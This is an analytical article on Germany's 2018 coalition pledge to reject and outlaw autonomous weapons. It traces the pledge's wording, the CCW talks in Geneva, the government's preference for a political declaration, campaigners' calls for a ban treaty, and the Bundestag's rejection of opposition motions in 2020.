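# Germany's 2018 coalition pledge to reject and outlaw autonomous weapons

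## What the pledge says and the Geneva talks it was aimed at

In February 2018 Germany's Christian Democrats (CDU), their Bavarian sister party (CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD) agreed on a coalition programme. In it they reject autonomous weapons that are beyond human control and say they want to outlaw them worldwide. An autonomous weapon in this sense is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats speak of lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS, and dispute the exact definition. States had been discussing them in Geneva since 2014, under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. The German government then sought a political declaration there, a joint statement by states that is not legally binding. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations seeking a treaty, objected that this fell short of the promise.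 Whether it did depends largely on the meaning of "ächten", the German verb translated here as "outlaw".

### The two sentences and their drafts

The pledge reads, "Autonome Waffensysteme, die der Verfügung des Menschen entzogen sind, lehnen wir ab ..." (We reject autonomous weapon systems that are beyond human control. We want to outlaw them worldwide.) Both sentences are on page 149 of the official edition, the Bundesregierung's *Koalitionsvertrag* (2018), which has no line numbers. In the version of 7 February, CDU, CSU und SPD's *Ein neuer Aufbruch für Europa* (2018), they are on page 151, lines 7062 and 7063. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Diplomats vs. Robots* (2020), Lorenz Rubner, a doctoral researcher in international law at Bochum, cites the pledge as paragraph 7027, but line 7027 of the February version is in a passage on the Council of Europe.

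The pledge sits in the foreign policy chapter, in a section on disarmament and arms exports. Just above it, the parties call for explosive weapons to be outlawed ("geächtet") in densely populated areas, and recall the barrel bombs of the Syrian war. Just below it, they undertake to keep pressing for international arms control to include armed drones. They treat these drones, which humans pilot remotely, as a separate matter. Ten pages later, they leave the arming of Germany's leased drones to a later vote of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, after a legal and ethical review. In the disarmament section, the parties also promise to tighten the arms-export guidelines before the end of 2018, but for autonomous weapons they set no date and name neither a forum nor a kind of instrument.

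The pledge was only weeks old. In the exploratory paper of 12 January 2018, which prepared the coalition negotiations, CDU, CSU und SPD (2018) had made a narrower promise: "Völkerrechtswidrige Tötungen durch autonome Waffensysteme lehnen wir ab und wollen sie weltweit ächten" (page 27, lines 1207 and 1208). This rejected only those killings by autonomous weapons that violate international law, not the weapons themselves. Such killings are already unlawful whatever the weapon, so the January promise committed the parties to almost nothing new.

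By 5 February the negotiators had changed this. Their working draft, *Entwurf KoaV*, gives autonomous weapons their own paragraph among the disarmament aims, already in the final wording (page 134, lines 6269 and 6270). In the defence section of the final agreement, the parties reject unlawful killings "kategorisch" (categorically), including killings by drones. The February pledge on autonomous weapons is therefore much stronger than the January version, though the word "kategorisch" moved to the passage on killings.

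The working draft also opens with a note for the negotiators that gives priority in principle to formulations with "werden" (will), but not to those with "wollen" (want to). The promise to outlaw autonomous weapons uses "wollen", while the sentence on drones beneath it uses "werden". This suggests that outlawing autonomous weapons was a lower priority, but it is weak evidence because the note was a working one that the parties left out of the published agreement.

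### What a coalition agreement binds

A coalition agreement (Koalitionsvertrag) is the written programme that German parties sign before they govern together. The state does not sign it, no law requires one, and no court will enforce it. Members of the Bundestag are subject only to their conscience under Article 38 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, and the chancellor sets the guidelines of policy under Article 65. The agreement holds because each partner can leave the coalition.

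A coalition agreement can bind its parties quite tightly in political terms. In the January paper, CDU, CSU and SPD agreed that their parliamentary groups would vote together, even on matters outside the agreed policy, and ruled out shifting majorities. An SPD member who wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons therefore could not vote for one with the opposition without breaking ranks. The parties also planned to review, halfway through the term, what they had carried out and what new projects events had made necessary.

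Germany can change its own export guidelines, but it can't outlaw a weapon worldwide without other states. The lack of a worldwide ban would therefore not by itself show that the government broke its promise. A fairer test is whether the government tried to obtain what the coalition parties had promised.

### "Verfügung" and "ächten"

"Der Verfügung des Menschen entzogen" is an odd way to describe a weapon. Verfügung is the power to dispose of something, as in "zur Verfügung" (at one's disposal), and entzogen means withdrawn or removed. Taken literally, the phrase describes a machine that nobody has at their disposal any longer, which no army wants to buy.

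A loitering munition is a small drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and dives on it. If a commander picks the area and the hour but software picks the vehicle to hit, the German wording of the pledge supports two readings. On the literal reading, the commander still has the weapon at their disposal, having sent it there, so the pledge does not cover it. On a more generous reading, the commander has lost the control that matters, the choice of what to strike, so the pledge does cover it.

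Translators who use the word "control", as Rubner does, bring the phrase closer to the language of the Geneva talks. In those talks, human control means that a person keeps enough understanding of a weapon, and enough influence over it, to decide on the use of force. Diplomats often write "meaningful" or "effective" human control, but the coalition parties used neither adjective.

Ächten is harder to translate, because in modern German it can mean either to prohibit by treaty or to condemn in public. It comes from the Acht, a medieval penalty that put a person outside the protection of the law. Stop Killer Robots translates it as "ban", while Rubner's version on the Völkerrechtsblog uses "condemn". If the parties meant "ban", they promised to seek a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it, whereas a strongly worded political declaration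 would be enough if they meant "condemn".

The agreement offers some support for both readings. In the paragraph on explosive weapons, the parties want their use in towns outlawed "in aller Deutlichkeit" (in no uncertain terms), a phrase that suits a condemnation better than a treaty. Germany and some eighty other states later endorsed a political declaration on that subject, not a treaty, in Dublin in November 2022. But that paragraph concerns how armies use lawful arms, whereas the pledge on autonomous weapons concerns a class of weapons. A German reader who meets the Ächtung of chemical weapons or landmines will think of the treaties that prohibit them. On balance, the treaty reading is more natural, though it isn't the only one. The parties could have removed the doubt by adding "völkerrechtlich" (under international law), a word they had used four years earlier.

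### The sentence in 2013, 2021 and 2025

In 2013 the same three parties pledged to work for a "völkerrechtliche Ächtung" (outlawing under international law) of fully automated weapon systems that take the decision on the use of weapons away from humans. The same sentence included a clause on armed drones. In 2018 the parties kept the drone clause almost word for word, adding "auch künftig" (in future too), but rewrote the clause on autonomous weapons.

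| Agreement | Weapons meant | What the parties undertake |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 (CDU, CSU, SPD) | Fully automated systems that take the decision on the use of weapons away from humans | To work for outlawing them under international law |
| 2018 (CDU, CSU, SPD) | Autonomous systems beyond human control | To reject them; they "want to" outlaw them worldwide |
| 2021 (SPD, Greens, FDP) | Lethal autonomous systems completely beyond human control | To reject them and actively push for outlawing them internationally |
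| 2025 (CDU, CSU, SPD) | No such sentence in the foreign and defence policy pages | Nothing specific to these weapons |

The loss of "under international law" matters most, because with those words in place a government could hardly have presented a non-binding declaration as fulfilling its promise. The parties also dropped the earlier clause about the decision on the use of weapons, which would have been more likely to cover the loitering munition. They replaced "fully automated" with the Geneva term "autonomous", and added a flat rejection and the word "worldwide". "Worldwide" makes the pledge sound more ambitious, but a government could also cite it as a reason to turn down any treaty that only willing states would join.

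The 2018 pledge does not contain the word "lethal", although the title of the Geneva talks did. As written, the parties therefore also rejected systems beyond human control that destroy equipment or injure without killing. In 2021 the SPD formed a government with the Greens and the liberal FDP, and the new partners added "lethal" and "completely". The second word narrows the pledge further, because it might not cover a weapon that leaves humans even one function, such as an abort button.

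The verb in the 2021 pledge is firmer. Küchenmeister, Brakel and Pletsch (2021), in *New German “Traffic Light Coalition” Ambivalent About Legally Binding Action*, translate the pledge as "actively pushing for their international rejection". The German word for "rejection" is again Ächtung, so the translation makes the text look weaker than it was, though the German branch of Stop Killer Robots had reason to regret that it did not mention binding law.

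The original three parties were back in coalition by 2025, but the foreign and defence policy pages of the SPD's *Koalitionsvertrag 2025* (2025) contain no equivalent pledge. They describe arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament as a long-term goal (lines 3976 and 3977), directly after a sentence on the need to raise defence spending. Among other technologies, the parties want to promote artificial intelligence and unmanned systems, including ones capable of combat, for the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces (lines 4179 to 4181). The government could still hold to the 2018 pledge despite its absence from those pages.

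### How the Geneva forum works

The talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty that states adopted in 1980. The main text contains the rules on membership, meetings and amendments, while five separate protocols contain the prohibitions and restrictions. They cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A state that joins chooses which protocols to accept, but must accept at least two. By early 2018 about 125 states had joined, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. This membership is the CCW's main appeal for a government that wants the major military powers to take part in the talks.

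Advocates of a ban on autonomous weapons often cite the fourth protocol, of October 1995. It prohibits the use of laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, and their transfer to anyone else. States banned these lasers preventively, while they were in development and before they had become an ordinary weapon of war or injured many people.

The precedent shows that the CCW can act early, but it is less clear how far it applies to autonomous weapons. A blinding laser is a device that can be defined by its purpose, and armies could do without it. The protocol does not ban lasers used for other military purposes, such as range-finding, even if they incidentally blind someone. Autonomy, by contrast, is a function that engineers can build into many kinds of weapon, often through software, and several armies expect a great deal from it.

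The CCW parties decide by consensus, so a single determined objector can block a new protocol. It can also block a negotiating mandate, the decision that lets a group negotiate an instrument rather than only discuss one. Governments have twice avoided this obstacle by concluding treaties outside the CCW, on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and on cluster munitions in 2008. Germany joined both. But the cluster munitions treaty still lacks the key states that make and use these weapons, as Rubner notes on the Völkerrechtsblog.

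### From informal talks to a formal group

The CCW parties took up autonomous weapons at an informal meeting of experts in May 2014, chaired by France. Germany's disarmament ambassador in Geneva, Michael Biontino, chaired the next two meetings, in April 2015 and April 2016, each a week long. At these informal meetings, delegations and invited specialists exchanged views on the technology, the law of war and the ethics, and the chair reported on the discussion without committing any state to the contents.

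Participants in the 2016 meeting recommended that the CCW's review conference, held every five years, consider setting up a formal body. The conference set one up in December 2016, and this Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. (Rubner dates the group to 2014, when the informal meetings began.) Germany had thus helped move the subject from informal discussion to an official process, and it had a stake in that process when the coalition parties wrote the pledge.

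Unpaid contributions from member states forced the cancellation of the group's first session, planned for August 2017. It first met that November, for five days, chaired by the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill. Participants affirmed that international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, applies fully to these weapons, and agreed to continue talks in 2018. They had no common definition of the weapons and no mandate to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots counted 22 states that wanted a ban. Major military powers saw no need for new law, and France and Germany had proposed a political declaration in a joint working paper.

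The date of that paper makes it harder to read "ächten" as a plain promise of a treaty. German diplomats submitted it on behalf of a caretaker government of CDU, CSU and SPD, and three months later the same parties wrote that they wanted to outlaw the weapons worldwide. They may have seen the declaration as a first step towards that, or they may have chosen the verb without considering the paper; the agreement doesn't indicate which. The new government took office on 14 March 2018, and the GGE's next session opened on 9 April.

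## The government's case: reach a ban by steps that every state can accept

The Greens, then in opposition, soon sent the new government 25 questions about what it was doing to keep the pledge. The Foreign Office replied on 2 July 2018, ahead of the GGE's August session. Bundestag paper 19/3219, *Regulierung von Autonomen Waffensystemen* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2018), records the exchange. In it, the government explains its reasoning, but only for weapons that remove humans entirely from the decision over life and death.

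### Why the government did not ask for a ban first

The government wrote that an international Ächtung (outlawing) of lethal autonomous weapons appeared "aktuell nicht durchsetzbar" (not achievable at present) because the CCW parties, who decide by consensus, held such different positions. It would therefore look for options that encouraged every party to take steps towards preventing these weapons. It would first seek a mandate to negotiate a political declaration setting out the principle of effective human control over all future weapon systems, and then seek agreement on transparency measures and a military code of conduct. Its final aim was still to outlaw lethal autonomous weapons.

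The government treated a declaration as only a first step and the Ächtung as out of reach for now, which removes much of the doubt that "ächten" meant a ban rather than a condemnation. Dahlmann and Dickow, then researchers at the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP), a foreign policy institute in Berlin, likewise report in *Präventive Regulierung autonomer Waffensysteme* (2019) that the long-term aim of the foreign minister, the Social Democrat Heiko Maas, was a binding ban.

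The government hoped that its joint working paper with France would bridge the gap between states with very different interests and keep hardened positions from stalling the talks. Dahlmann and Dickow's analysis gave this reasoning some support. They counted 28 states that had called for a ban, but the United States, Russia, Israel and South Korea opposed one. States were largely divided by whether they had the means and the wish to build such weapons. Dahlmann and Dickow therefore thought a CCW protocol banning the weapons was unlikely and a compromise, such as a political declaration, was more likely. They added that a treaty outside the UN might still influence norms without at first binding the states that mattered most.

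But the major powers had not accepted a declaration either. In November 2017 the United States told the GGE that it did not support one at that time, according to Acheson's *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (2017), written for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. Israel thought it too early even to define the weapons, and Russia wanted "little steps". If disagreement among the parties was a reason not to seek a ban, it was also a reason to doubt that they would agree on a declaration. The government could fairly argue that a declaration was easier to obtain, but it had no evidence that every state would accept one.

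### What the government conceded

When the Greens asked about progress since 2013, the government admitted that the talks had become more substantive but still fell short of its aim of concrete progress towards an Ächtung (outlawing).

The government also ruled out a national law. When the Greens asked whether Germany would outlaw the weapons at home whatever happened in Geneva, the government replied that humanitarian law and arms control treaties already bound Germany, so it planned no further legislation to carry out the pledge. This is a poor reason, because if existing law were enough, Germany would not need a new international rule either. A national law was also the one measure that no other state could veto. Still, the coalition parties had promised to outlaw the weapons worldwide without mentioning German law, so the refusal alone did not break the pledge. The government added that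 it had no national research projects on lethal autonomous weapons and planned none.

In the last and most direct of their 25 questions, the Greens asked whether the government would press the CCW to adopt, from 2019, a mandate to negotiate a prohibition treaty. The government replied only by referring to its answer to question 6. There it had written that other states had received the Franco-German working paper with interest, and that the paper's options were so far the only concrete suggestions for the group's work in 2019. That answer contains neither a yes nor a no to a treaty mandate. But two questions earlier the government had said it would seek a mandate for a declaration, so in practice the reply was a no.

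The remark about the only concrete suggestions was soon out of date. In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a legally binding instrument to guarantee meaningful human control over selecting and attacking targets, according to *Crunch Time* (2019), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX. Germany could have joined that proposal.

### The Franco-German paper, proposal by proposal

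France and Germany called a prohibition premature when they presented the paper, CCW/GGE.1/2017/WP.4, in November 2017. Acheson noted that they preferred non-binding "soft law", and the paper offered four such measures.

The political declaration came first, and the other measures were to build on it. Its core was the principle of effective human control, but the government described the principle's scope in two ways. In answer 3 to the Greens, the government applied it to all future lethal autonomous weapons, which makes little sense if those are by definition weapons that humans do not control. In answer 23, it applied the principle to all future weapon systems, which would in effect reject any weapon without such control and is much closer to the pledge. In either case, a declaration needed some explanation of what control means. The government called minimum standards for control central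 to the talks, but Dahlmann and Dickow found that Germany had no working definition of the weapons, and urged it to explain what it meant by human control, for example in a defence ministry strategy paper.

The transparency measures probably concerned weapons reviews, in which a state checks whether a new weapon would be lawful. In November 2017, France and Germany were among the states that called for these reviews and for more openness about them. Brazil was willing to standardise the reviews further, but said a multilateral instrument would still be needed.

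States would then adopt a politically binding, but not legally binding, code of conduct for their armed forces. The Nobel Women's Initiative, a group led by female Nobel Peace Prize winners, warned that a code was insufficient and might legitimise research towards fully autonomous weapons. The paper did not rule out related research. The Greens asked whether the paper was compatible with French plans to spend 100 million euros a year on artificial intelligence for weapons. The government answered that France opposed developing lethal autonomous weapons, but that this did not exclude research on AI for weapons with some autonomous functions.

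The fourth proposal was a scientific advisory body within the CCW, where states could exchange information on new technology. Cuba and Brazil disliked the idea of an expert group with limited membership, and the government left the body out of the plan it gave the Greens for August 2018. It was already funding a similar group outside the CCW, the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW). This group of researchers, led by the SWP, presented its findings alongside GGE sessions. The government named no sum, but counted the funding among its measures to keep the pledge. Among other things, iPRAW suggested naming the specific algorithmic methods in use instead of saying "artificial intelligence". The funding does not seem to have secured the SWP's approval, since two of its researchers criticized the missing definition.

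The paper as a whole had a mixed reception. Japan called it "persuasive and valuable", and Italy thought the declaration merited consideration. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems at the First and Second U.N. GGE Meetings* (Evans, 2018) lists the EU, Belgium, Spain and Switzerland as early supporters. Switzerland made the best case for the declaration, arguing that it was a pragmatic next step that could create momentum and commit states to a certain level of human control. Brazil wanted a treaty but did not entirely reject a declaration if it helped to produce a definition. Algeria wanted a legal prohibition first and other mechanisms afterwards.

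### Whether the pledge changed the diplomacy

There is little sign that it did. The Greens had asked the government to list what it and its predecessor, a coalition of the same parties, had done towards an Ächtung since 2013. The government's reply starts with the informal talks of 2014, which the government said had come about largely on its initiative, and continues through the German chairmanship to the working paper and iPRAW. The only item it dates to 2018 is a workshop with France for diplomats and civil society, which repeated one held in 2017. The plan for August 2018 was also the working paper's plan, without the advisory body. The same parties had already promised an Ächtung under international law in 2013, so the final aim was not new either.

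The reasons for the existing approach had not changed either. *Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »*, an analysis from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), describes Germany's conflicting interests. The German public was uneasy about military force, but the government was drafting a strategy to make Germany a leader in AI and wanted a common position with France, which would not support a full ban. ECFR described the resulting position as "aimed at pleasing everyone".

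Germany's proposed declaration did not win enough support in August 2018. PAX reported that Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the states that told the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) it was too early for any concrete measure. The group recommended only that talks continue, so neither Germany's declaration nor the treaty sought by Austria, Brazil and Chile received a mandate. Frank Sauer, an expert on these weapons who attended with a group of scientists campaigning for a ban, told ECFR that the declaration was a good first step, but he feared that some countries would join it to prevent any further steps.

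### Maas and the Berlin conference

More senior people did get involved after the pledge. Foreign Minister Heiko Maas took up the subject himself, and on 15 March 2019 he hosted a conference on arms control and new technology at the Foreign Office in Berlin. According to the Security and Human Rights Monitor, 450 diplomats and experts attended. Campaigners were protesting for a treaty the same month.

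Maas (2019), in *Speech by Federal Foreign Minister Heiko Maas at the conference*, began with Fritz Haber, the German chemist who made mass-produced fertiliser possible and later helped the army use poison gas. States banned gas weapons only in 1925, after they had killed tens of thousands of soldiers, and Maas concluded that rules almost always come too late. He called killer robots a red line and an attack on human dignity and "on the heart of our constitution", and warned of "flash wars" in which automated systems escalate a conflict on their own. He wanted states to make progress in Geneva that year by enshrining effective human control over all lethal weapons, which he saw as a major step towards a global prohibition.

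Maas was presenting the July 2018 plan again, with far more urgency. His example of Haber does not fit the plan well, because the rule that came too late in 1925 was a treaty, while Maas was asking for a principle first and a prohibition at some later date. Listeners could easily miss that order. Arms Control Today's *Germany Seeks Control for New Weapons* (2019) reported that Maas had called for rules to ban fully autonomous weapons, as if the ban were his immediate request.

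The conference also covered missiles, cyberattacks and biotechnology. Maas and the Swedish and Dutch foreign ministers, Margot Wallström and Stef Blok, issued a joint political declaration to put new technologies on the arms control agenda. It was not the declaration on human control that Germany wanted from the CCW parties.

### The eleven guiding principles

In November 2019 the CCW parties adopted a list of eleven principles. The GGE had drawn up ten "possible" principles in 2018. In 2019 it dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh, on human-machine interaction, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

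| Principle | Content |
|---|---|
| a | International humanitarian law applies fully to all weapon systems |
| b | Humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons; accountability cannot pass to machines |
| c | Human-machine interaction should ensure that the use of weapons complies with international law |
| d | States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible human chain of command and control |
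| e | States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon |
| f | States should consider hacking, proliferation and the risk that terrorists acquire the weapons |
| g | Risk assessment belongs in design, development, testing and deployment |
| h | States should consider using the technology to uphold humanitarian law |
| i | Policymakers should not treat the technology as if it were human |
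| j | Policy measures should not hamper peaceful uses |
| k | The CCW offers an appropriate framework for the issue |

Maas had promoted the list before its adoption. On 26 September 2019, at the UN in New York, foreign ministers from France, Germany and dozens of other countries endorsed a declaration on these weapons, as Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Ban Treaty Only Credible Solution* (2019) reported. Acting as the Alliance for Multilateralism, a Franco-German initiative, they attached the eleven principles and called on states to apply and expand them. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British group that scrutinises new weapons, remarks in *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019) that this allowed France and Germany to say they had worked for a political declaration, although the content was the same. The declaration also came only from willing states, whereas Germany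 had argued for going slowly so that everyone would agree.

All 125 parties agreed on the guiding principles on 15 November. In the German Federal Foreign Office's *Foreign Minister Maas on agreement of guiding principles* (2019), Maas says the agreement brings Germany "a big step closer" to a worldwide ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons. He says it was the parties' first consensus on what he calls red lines, reached after five years of difficult negotiations and despite substantial opposition. The ministry adds that the principles include many proposals from a draft declaration that France and Germany submitted in 2018. Maas also says that Germany is still far from its objective and that the principles are only a foundation for regulation.

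By the government's standard this was a success, since the United States and Russia had agreed to the text. But they had conceded little. Moyes points out that no state had disputed that humanitarian law applied to these weapons. Principle e repeats an existing treaty duty, and the argument behind principle h, that new weapons technology can reduce harm, came mainly from the United States. The term "red lines" overstated the principles, which prohibit no weapon and do not mention a ban as a goal.

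The eleven principles also lack the central principle of Germany's plan, effective human control over weapons. Principle d mentions human control only as part of a chain of command. A state could meet that requirement with a weapon that picks its own targets, as long as an officer is accountable for it. Principle c comes closer, but does not specify how much a human must decide, or when. The principles also do not include a code of conduct, an advisory body or any duty to share information about weapons reviews.

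The parties agreed to draft a fuller normative framework by the CCW's review conference in 2021. France and Germany's *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021) proposed to reaffirm that the CCW "remains the appropriate forum", and cited principle k. That principle calls the CCW only "an appropriate framework", a difference that Moyes had noticed in 2019.

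## The campaigners' case: a promise to outlaw requires a treaty

German campaigners welcomed the pledge and then used it against the government. On 10 March 2019, five days before Maas's conference in Berlin, twelve organisations sent him an open letter as Stop Killer Robots in Deutschland (2019). They included Greenpeace, Oxfam and the church aid agencies Brot für die Welt and Misereor. Thomas Küchenmeister, who runs Facing Finance, a Berlin group that campaigns for responsible investment, signed as their spokesman.

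The signatories praised the coalition agreements of 2013 and 2018 for supporting a worldwide Ächtung (outlawing), and the German military's cyber command for announcing that it would not buy autonomous weapons. But they saw a "signifikanten Widerspruch" (significant contradiction) between the coalition agreement and a policy of proposing only a non-binding declaration. They doubted that the United States, Russia or Israel would join even a declaration. They had good reason for doubt, since the declaration had failed to win enough support at the talks of August 2018.

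The letter's one weak point is that the signatories relied on an expired agreement to show that Germany was bound to support treaty talks. They quoted the 2013 promise of outlawing under international law, which had the clearest wording in the campaigners' favour, but the parties had reworded that promise in 2018.

The campaigners asked Maas to call for negotiations on a ban treaty in Geneva, and to declare a national moratorium until states had agreed on a legally binding instrument. The government had in effect rejected a moratorium in July 2018, when it told the Greens that existing law was enough. Maas responded to the request for treaty negotiations at his conference by keeping to his order of steps.

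### The Berlin meeting of March 2019

A week later the international coalition came to Berlin for its first global meeting since 2014. It chose the city partly because it hoped the German government would become a leader on the issue, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2020). On 21 March campaigners in boiler suits gathered at the Brandenburg Gate with a life-sized robot called David Wreckham, which warned onlookers that not all robots would be friendly. About 200 people attended a public event that evening. Nearly 100 campaigners then spent two days at the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the Greens, planning how to obtain a treaty. They came from large organisations such as Amnesty International and PAX, and from smaller groups in Colombia, Kazakhstan, Cameroon and Lebanon.

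The campaign had allies outside the peace movement. Küchenmeister and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, the campaign's coordinator, met the Federation of German Industries (BDI), which represents arms makers such as Rheinmetall, among other companies. The BDI had urged the government to work for a binding ban, as had the German Informatics Society, which has 20,000 members, and the head of the Protestant Church in Germany. In a survey by the polling company Ipsos, 72 percent of Germans opposed autonomous weapons and 14 percent supported them. The government attributed its caution to the resistance of other states, not to business or public opinion.

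### Why a declaration was not enough

The government's tactical reason for preferring a declaration was to keep countries such as the United States in the talks. The campaigners in Berlin criticized this reasoning, as Werkhäuser (2019) reported for Deutsche Welle in *There Is Growing Resistance to Killer Robots Powered by Artificial Intelligence*.

Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997 for leading the campaign against landmines, thought this was a poor tactic. She argued that anyone waiting for the United States to support a ban would wait for ever. Shalal's Reuters report, *Germany urged to champion global treaty to ban 'killer robots'*, quotes her as telling reporters, "You cannot lead from the rear." Williams was speaking from experience, because states had concluded the landmine treaty without the United States.

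Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and co-founder of the campaign, thought a declaration could do harm by providing "perfect cover" for countries opposed to a ban, by which he meant states such as Russia, Israel and the United States. On this view, a government could endorse a principle, cite it whenever anyone asked for a treaty, and keep developing the weapons. Those three states had turned the declaration down, which counted against his argument, since governments looking for cover would be expected to accept it. His warning seems more plausible after November 2019, when all three accepted eleven guiding principles that prohibit nothing.

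Sharkey also predicted that the rest of Europe would soon follow if Germany backed a ban, but there was little to support this. *Für einen VN-Verbotsvertrag* (Keul, Brugger and colleagues, 2019), a Green motion in the Bundestag, names only two EU members, Ireland and Austria, among the 28 states then calling for a ban. France, Germany's partner in Geneva, opposed one. There was more support in the European Parliament, where 566 members had backed a resolution against these weapons in autumn 2018, according to a party conference motion of Bündnis 90/Die Grünen (the Greens), but they could not commit their governments.

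Wareham cited the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions as precedents in a statement that Human Rights Watch (2019) published the day before Maas's conference. Germany had helped to negotiate both treaties outside the CCW, and she called them "enormously effective" even without some major powers. She argued that a treaty works partly by stigmatizing a practice, which can put pressure on states that never sign. Russia, Israel, South Korea and the United States said in November 2018 that they would not support treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch saw their opposition as a reason to look for another route, while the German government saw it as a reason to ask for less.

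Human Rights Watch also cited the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons as an example of states acting without the major powers. That example is much less encouraging, because no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty and neither has Germany. The landmine campaign could also show the public many thousands of injured people, while Wareham was asking states to ban weapons before they came into use.

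Küchenmeister told Werkhäuser that a declaration "isn't enough to establish a ban" and that Germany should join the 28 states. By September, another round of talks had ended without results. In *Autonome Waffen*, Küchenmeister (2019) accused the United States, Russia, Britain, Australia, South Korea and Israel of dragging out the process and keeping the majority from negotiating binding rules. He thought the round might mark the end of the UN process.

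### From "ächten" to a negotiating mandate

The campaigners wanted Germany to join the 28 states and also to back the mandate that Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed in August 2018. The 28 states wanted to prohibit a class of weapons, while Austria, Brazil and Chile wanted a legal guarantee of human control. States could meet that second aim with a duty to keep humans in control, without first agreeing on a list of forbidden weapons.

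This brought the proposal close to the Franco-German declaration, which also had effective human control at its core. Germany could therefore have kept its principle and changed only the legal form. The government had an arguable case for staying out of the 28, but it is harder to see why Germany could not support both this mandate and its own declaration.

The campaigners argued, roughly, that a government that meant its promise to outlaw these weapons worldwide would support the proposal before the CCW for a mandate to negotiate a treaty. In their view, only a legal duty can outlaw a weapon, states create such duties by treaty, and they cannot negotiate a treaty within the CCW without a mandate.

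The campaigners' claim that only a legal duty would fulfil the pledge depends on reading "ächten" as "ban" rather than "condemn". The campaign goes further when it says that the 2013 and 2018 agreements committed Germany to work for a new treaty, since the 2018 pledge does not contain the word "treaty".

But the government did not rely on the weaker reading, as its answers to the Greens had shown. In his UN speech of September 2018, Maas called on states "to ban fully autonomous weapons – before it is too late!", in the English version quoted by Human Rights Watch. Once both sides accept that outlawing requires more than a declaration, they disagree mostly about timing. The pledge sets no date, and a government can sincerely want a treaty but think it unwise to demand one yet.

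The campaigners replied that delay was risky. Keul and colleagues argued that the more countries invested in military AI, the harder it would be to reverse the automation of weapons, and that some states were using the talks to gain time to catch up technologically. If that is right, a step-by-step approach could produce a ban only after the weapons had arrived, the outcome Maas had warned against with his example of poison gas.

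### The SPD's call for a ban

Some of the criticism came from Maas's own party. *Autonome Waffensysteme international ächten*, a statement by two SPD members of the Bundestag (Brunner and Hitschler, 2018), was issued on 31 August 2018, as the GGE session ended. It called for the clear aim of negotiating a binding ban treaty and described the joint blockade by the United States and Russia as irresponsible. The statement uses "ächten" (outlaw) in its title and "Verbotsvertrag" (ban treaty) in its text, which shows that these two coalition politicians understood outlawing to mean a ban by treaty.

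The whole SPD group followed early in 2019 with a position paper demanding a ban under international law. Hitschler, Brunner and Weber (2019) explained on 8 February, in *Keine Automatisierung der Kriegsführung*, that the group wanted the ban so that the coalition would carry out the pledges of 2013 and 2018 consistently. They categorically rejected the development, purchase and use of autonomous weapons. On force in general, they rejected only "offensive" force without human judgement, which leaves room for automatic air defence.

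The SPD, one of the parties that wrote the pledge, also read it as requiring a treaty, which is the best evidence that the campaigners had not invented that reading. But the open letter to Maas described the ban as the SPD group's long-term goal. That was compatible with the foreign minister's policy, and the SPD voted against treaty negotiations when the opposition put them to a vote.

### The motions the Bundestag rejected

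Katja Keul, the Greens' main voice on the subject, had also been pressing the matter abroad. In July 2019 she led the effort to have the parliamentary assembly of the OSCE, a security organisation of 57 states, call for negotiations on a ban. In August she became the first member of any parliament to take part in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

Her group's main motion, paper 19/10637 of June 2019, called on the government to declare itself explicitly for a ban and to call for negotiations on a binding ban treaty in the CCW. It also called for a national moratorium on developing and buying the weapons, as the UN expert Christof Heyns had proposed in 2013. The government was to encourage other EU states to do the same and work for a common EU position in favour of outlawing the weapons under international law. Keul and colleagues argued that aiming only for a declaration ignored the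 urgency of binding rules and contradicted the government's public statements.

The Bundestag voted on this motion and two others on 31 January 2020, while campaigners outside held up red cards. The majority rejected all three, as a committee had recommended in each case. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2020) contains the speeches and votes.

| Motion | Aim | For | Abstained | Against |
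|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19/10637 (Greens) | Support a UN ban treaty | Greens, Left | None | CDU/CSU, SPD, AfD, FDP |
| 19/5895 (Greens) | No money from the European Defence Fund for lethal autonomous weapons | Greens, Left, AfD | FDP | CDU/CSU, SPD |
| 19/9342 (Left) | German moratorium and a ban under international law | Left | Greens | CDU/CSU, SPD, AfD, FDP |

The vote on the European Defence Fund motion came after EU negotiators had already excluded these weapons from the fund, as the Greens themselves had noted in June 2019. The far-right AfD backed the motion because it wanted no European defence fund at all.

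Keul complained that Germany was not among the 28 states asking for treaty talks, although the Ächtung was "even in the coalition agreement". Kathrin Vogler of the Left said that non-binding declarations were useless and that the government should work for a ban, as the coalition had written.

Gisela Manderla of the CDU replied that nobody had yet defined autonomous weapons, so a refusal to fund them would have nothing to apply to. She wanted rules to come from an international forum such as the CCW, with as many states as possible, so that any votes on an Ächtung would produce binding results. Keul called out to ask about the coalition agreement, but Manderla did not answer. Her party colleague Nikolas Löbel argued that a national ban might improve Germany's moral standing but would reduce its influence, and that a country had to do research to know what to forbid. That is a serious objection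 to the moratorium, but it does not apply to the demand for treaty negotiations.

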